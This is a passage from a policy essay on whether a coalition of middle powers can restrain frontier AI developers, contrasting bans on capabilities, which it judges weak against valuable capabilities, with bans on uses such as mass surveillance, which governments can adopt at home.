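Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in the coalition's countries, and a forbidden capability would earn it another $20 billion elsewhere. If the coalition bans only *models* that have the capability, the developer can build the full model, sell a weaker version to the coalition and earn $120 billion. If the coalition shuts out any *company* that has built such a model anywhere, the developer earns $100 billion by keeping the rule and $90 billion by breaking it ($70 billion + $20 billion), so it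 keeps the rule. But if the capability is worth $40 billion, breaking the rule brings in $110 billion, and the developer gives up the coalition's market.

Only the harsher rule restrains what the company builds, and it fails when a capability is valuable enough, as self-improvement probably is. The harsher rule would also hurt the coalition, whose hospitals, banks and armies would lose access to the best models. Washington's cut-off of two Anthropic models in June 2026 probably did not make foreign governments more willing to cut off their own access.

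Researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues disagree about how far rules in one market can change AI elsewhere. European privacy law changed companies' behaviour around the world because running two data storage systems was expensive. Some argue that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customising a model for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. The second argument is stronger for frontier models, but rules will only have this effect if the government doesn't back down from them. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

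The coalition's members also depend on the countries they would have to pressure. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined an American-led partnership on chips and minerals in June 2026, three months before their leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues also discuss, concludes that middle powers cannot bind Washington and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. He is probably right about prohibitions on capabilities, at least for the near future.

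Prohibitions on uses are different because a government can follow one at home whatever other governments do. A ban on mass surveillance protects the people of a country that adopts it even if China and the United States stay out, as they have with the landmine treaty. If enough governments adopted the same ban, the others might begin to feel they had to explain why they hadn't, which Finnemore and Sikkink treat as the sign that a norm exists. Schwab and colleagues think countries can also fill many of the gaps in their own rules before anyone agrees on which capabilities to prohibit.

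A norm needs an act to forbid. The opponents of nuclear weapons had little influence over Washington or Moscow in the 1950s, but everybody knew which act they were condemning. The governments that signed as part of Helsinki's and Oslo's campaign, and later in Paris, have not yet condemned any act, though they could name one without American or Chinese permission.
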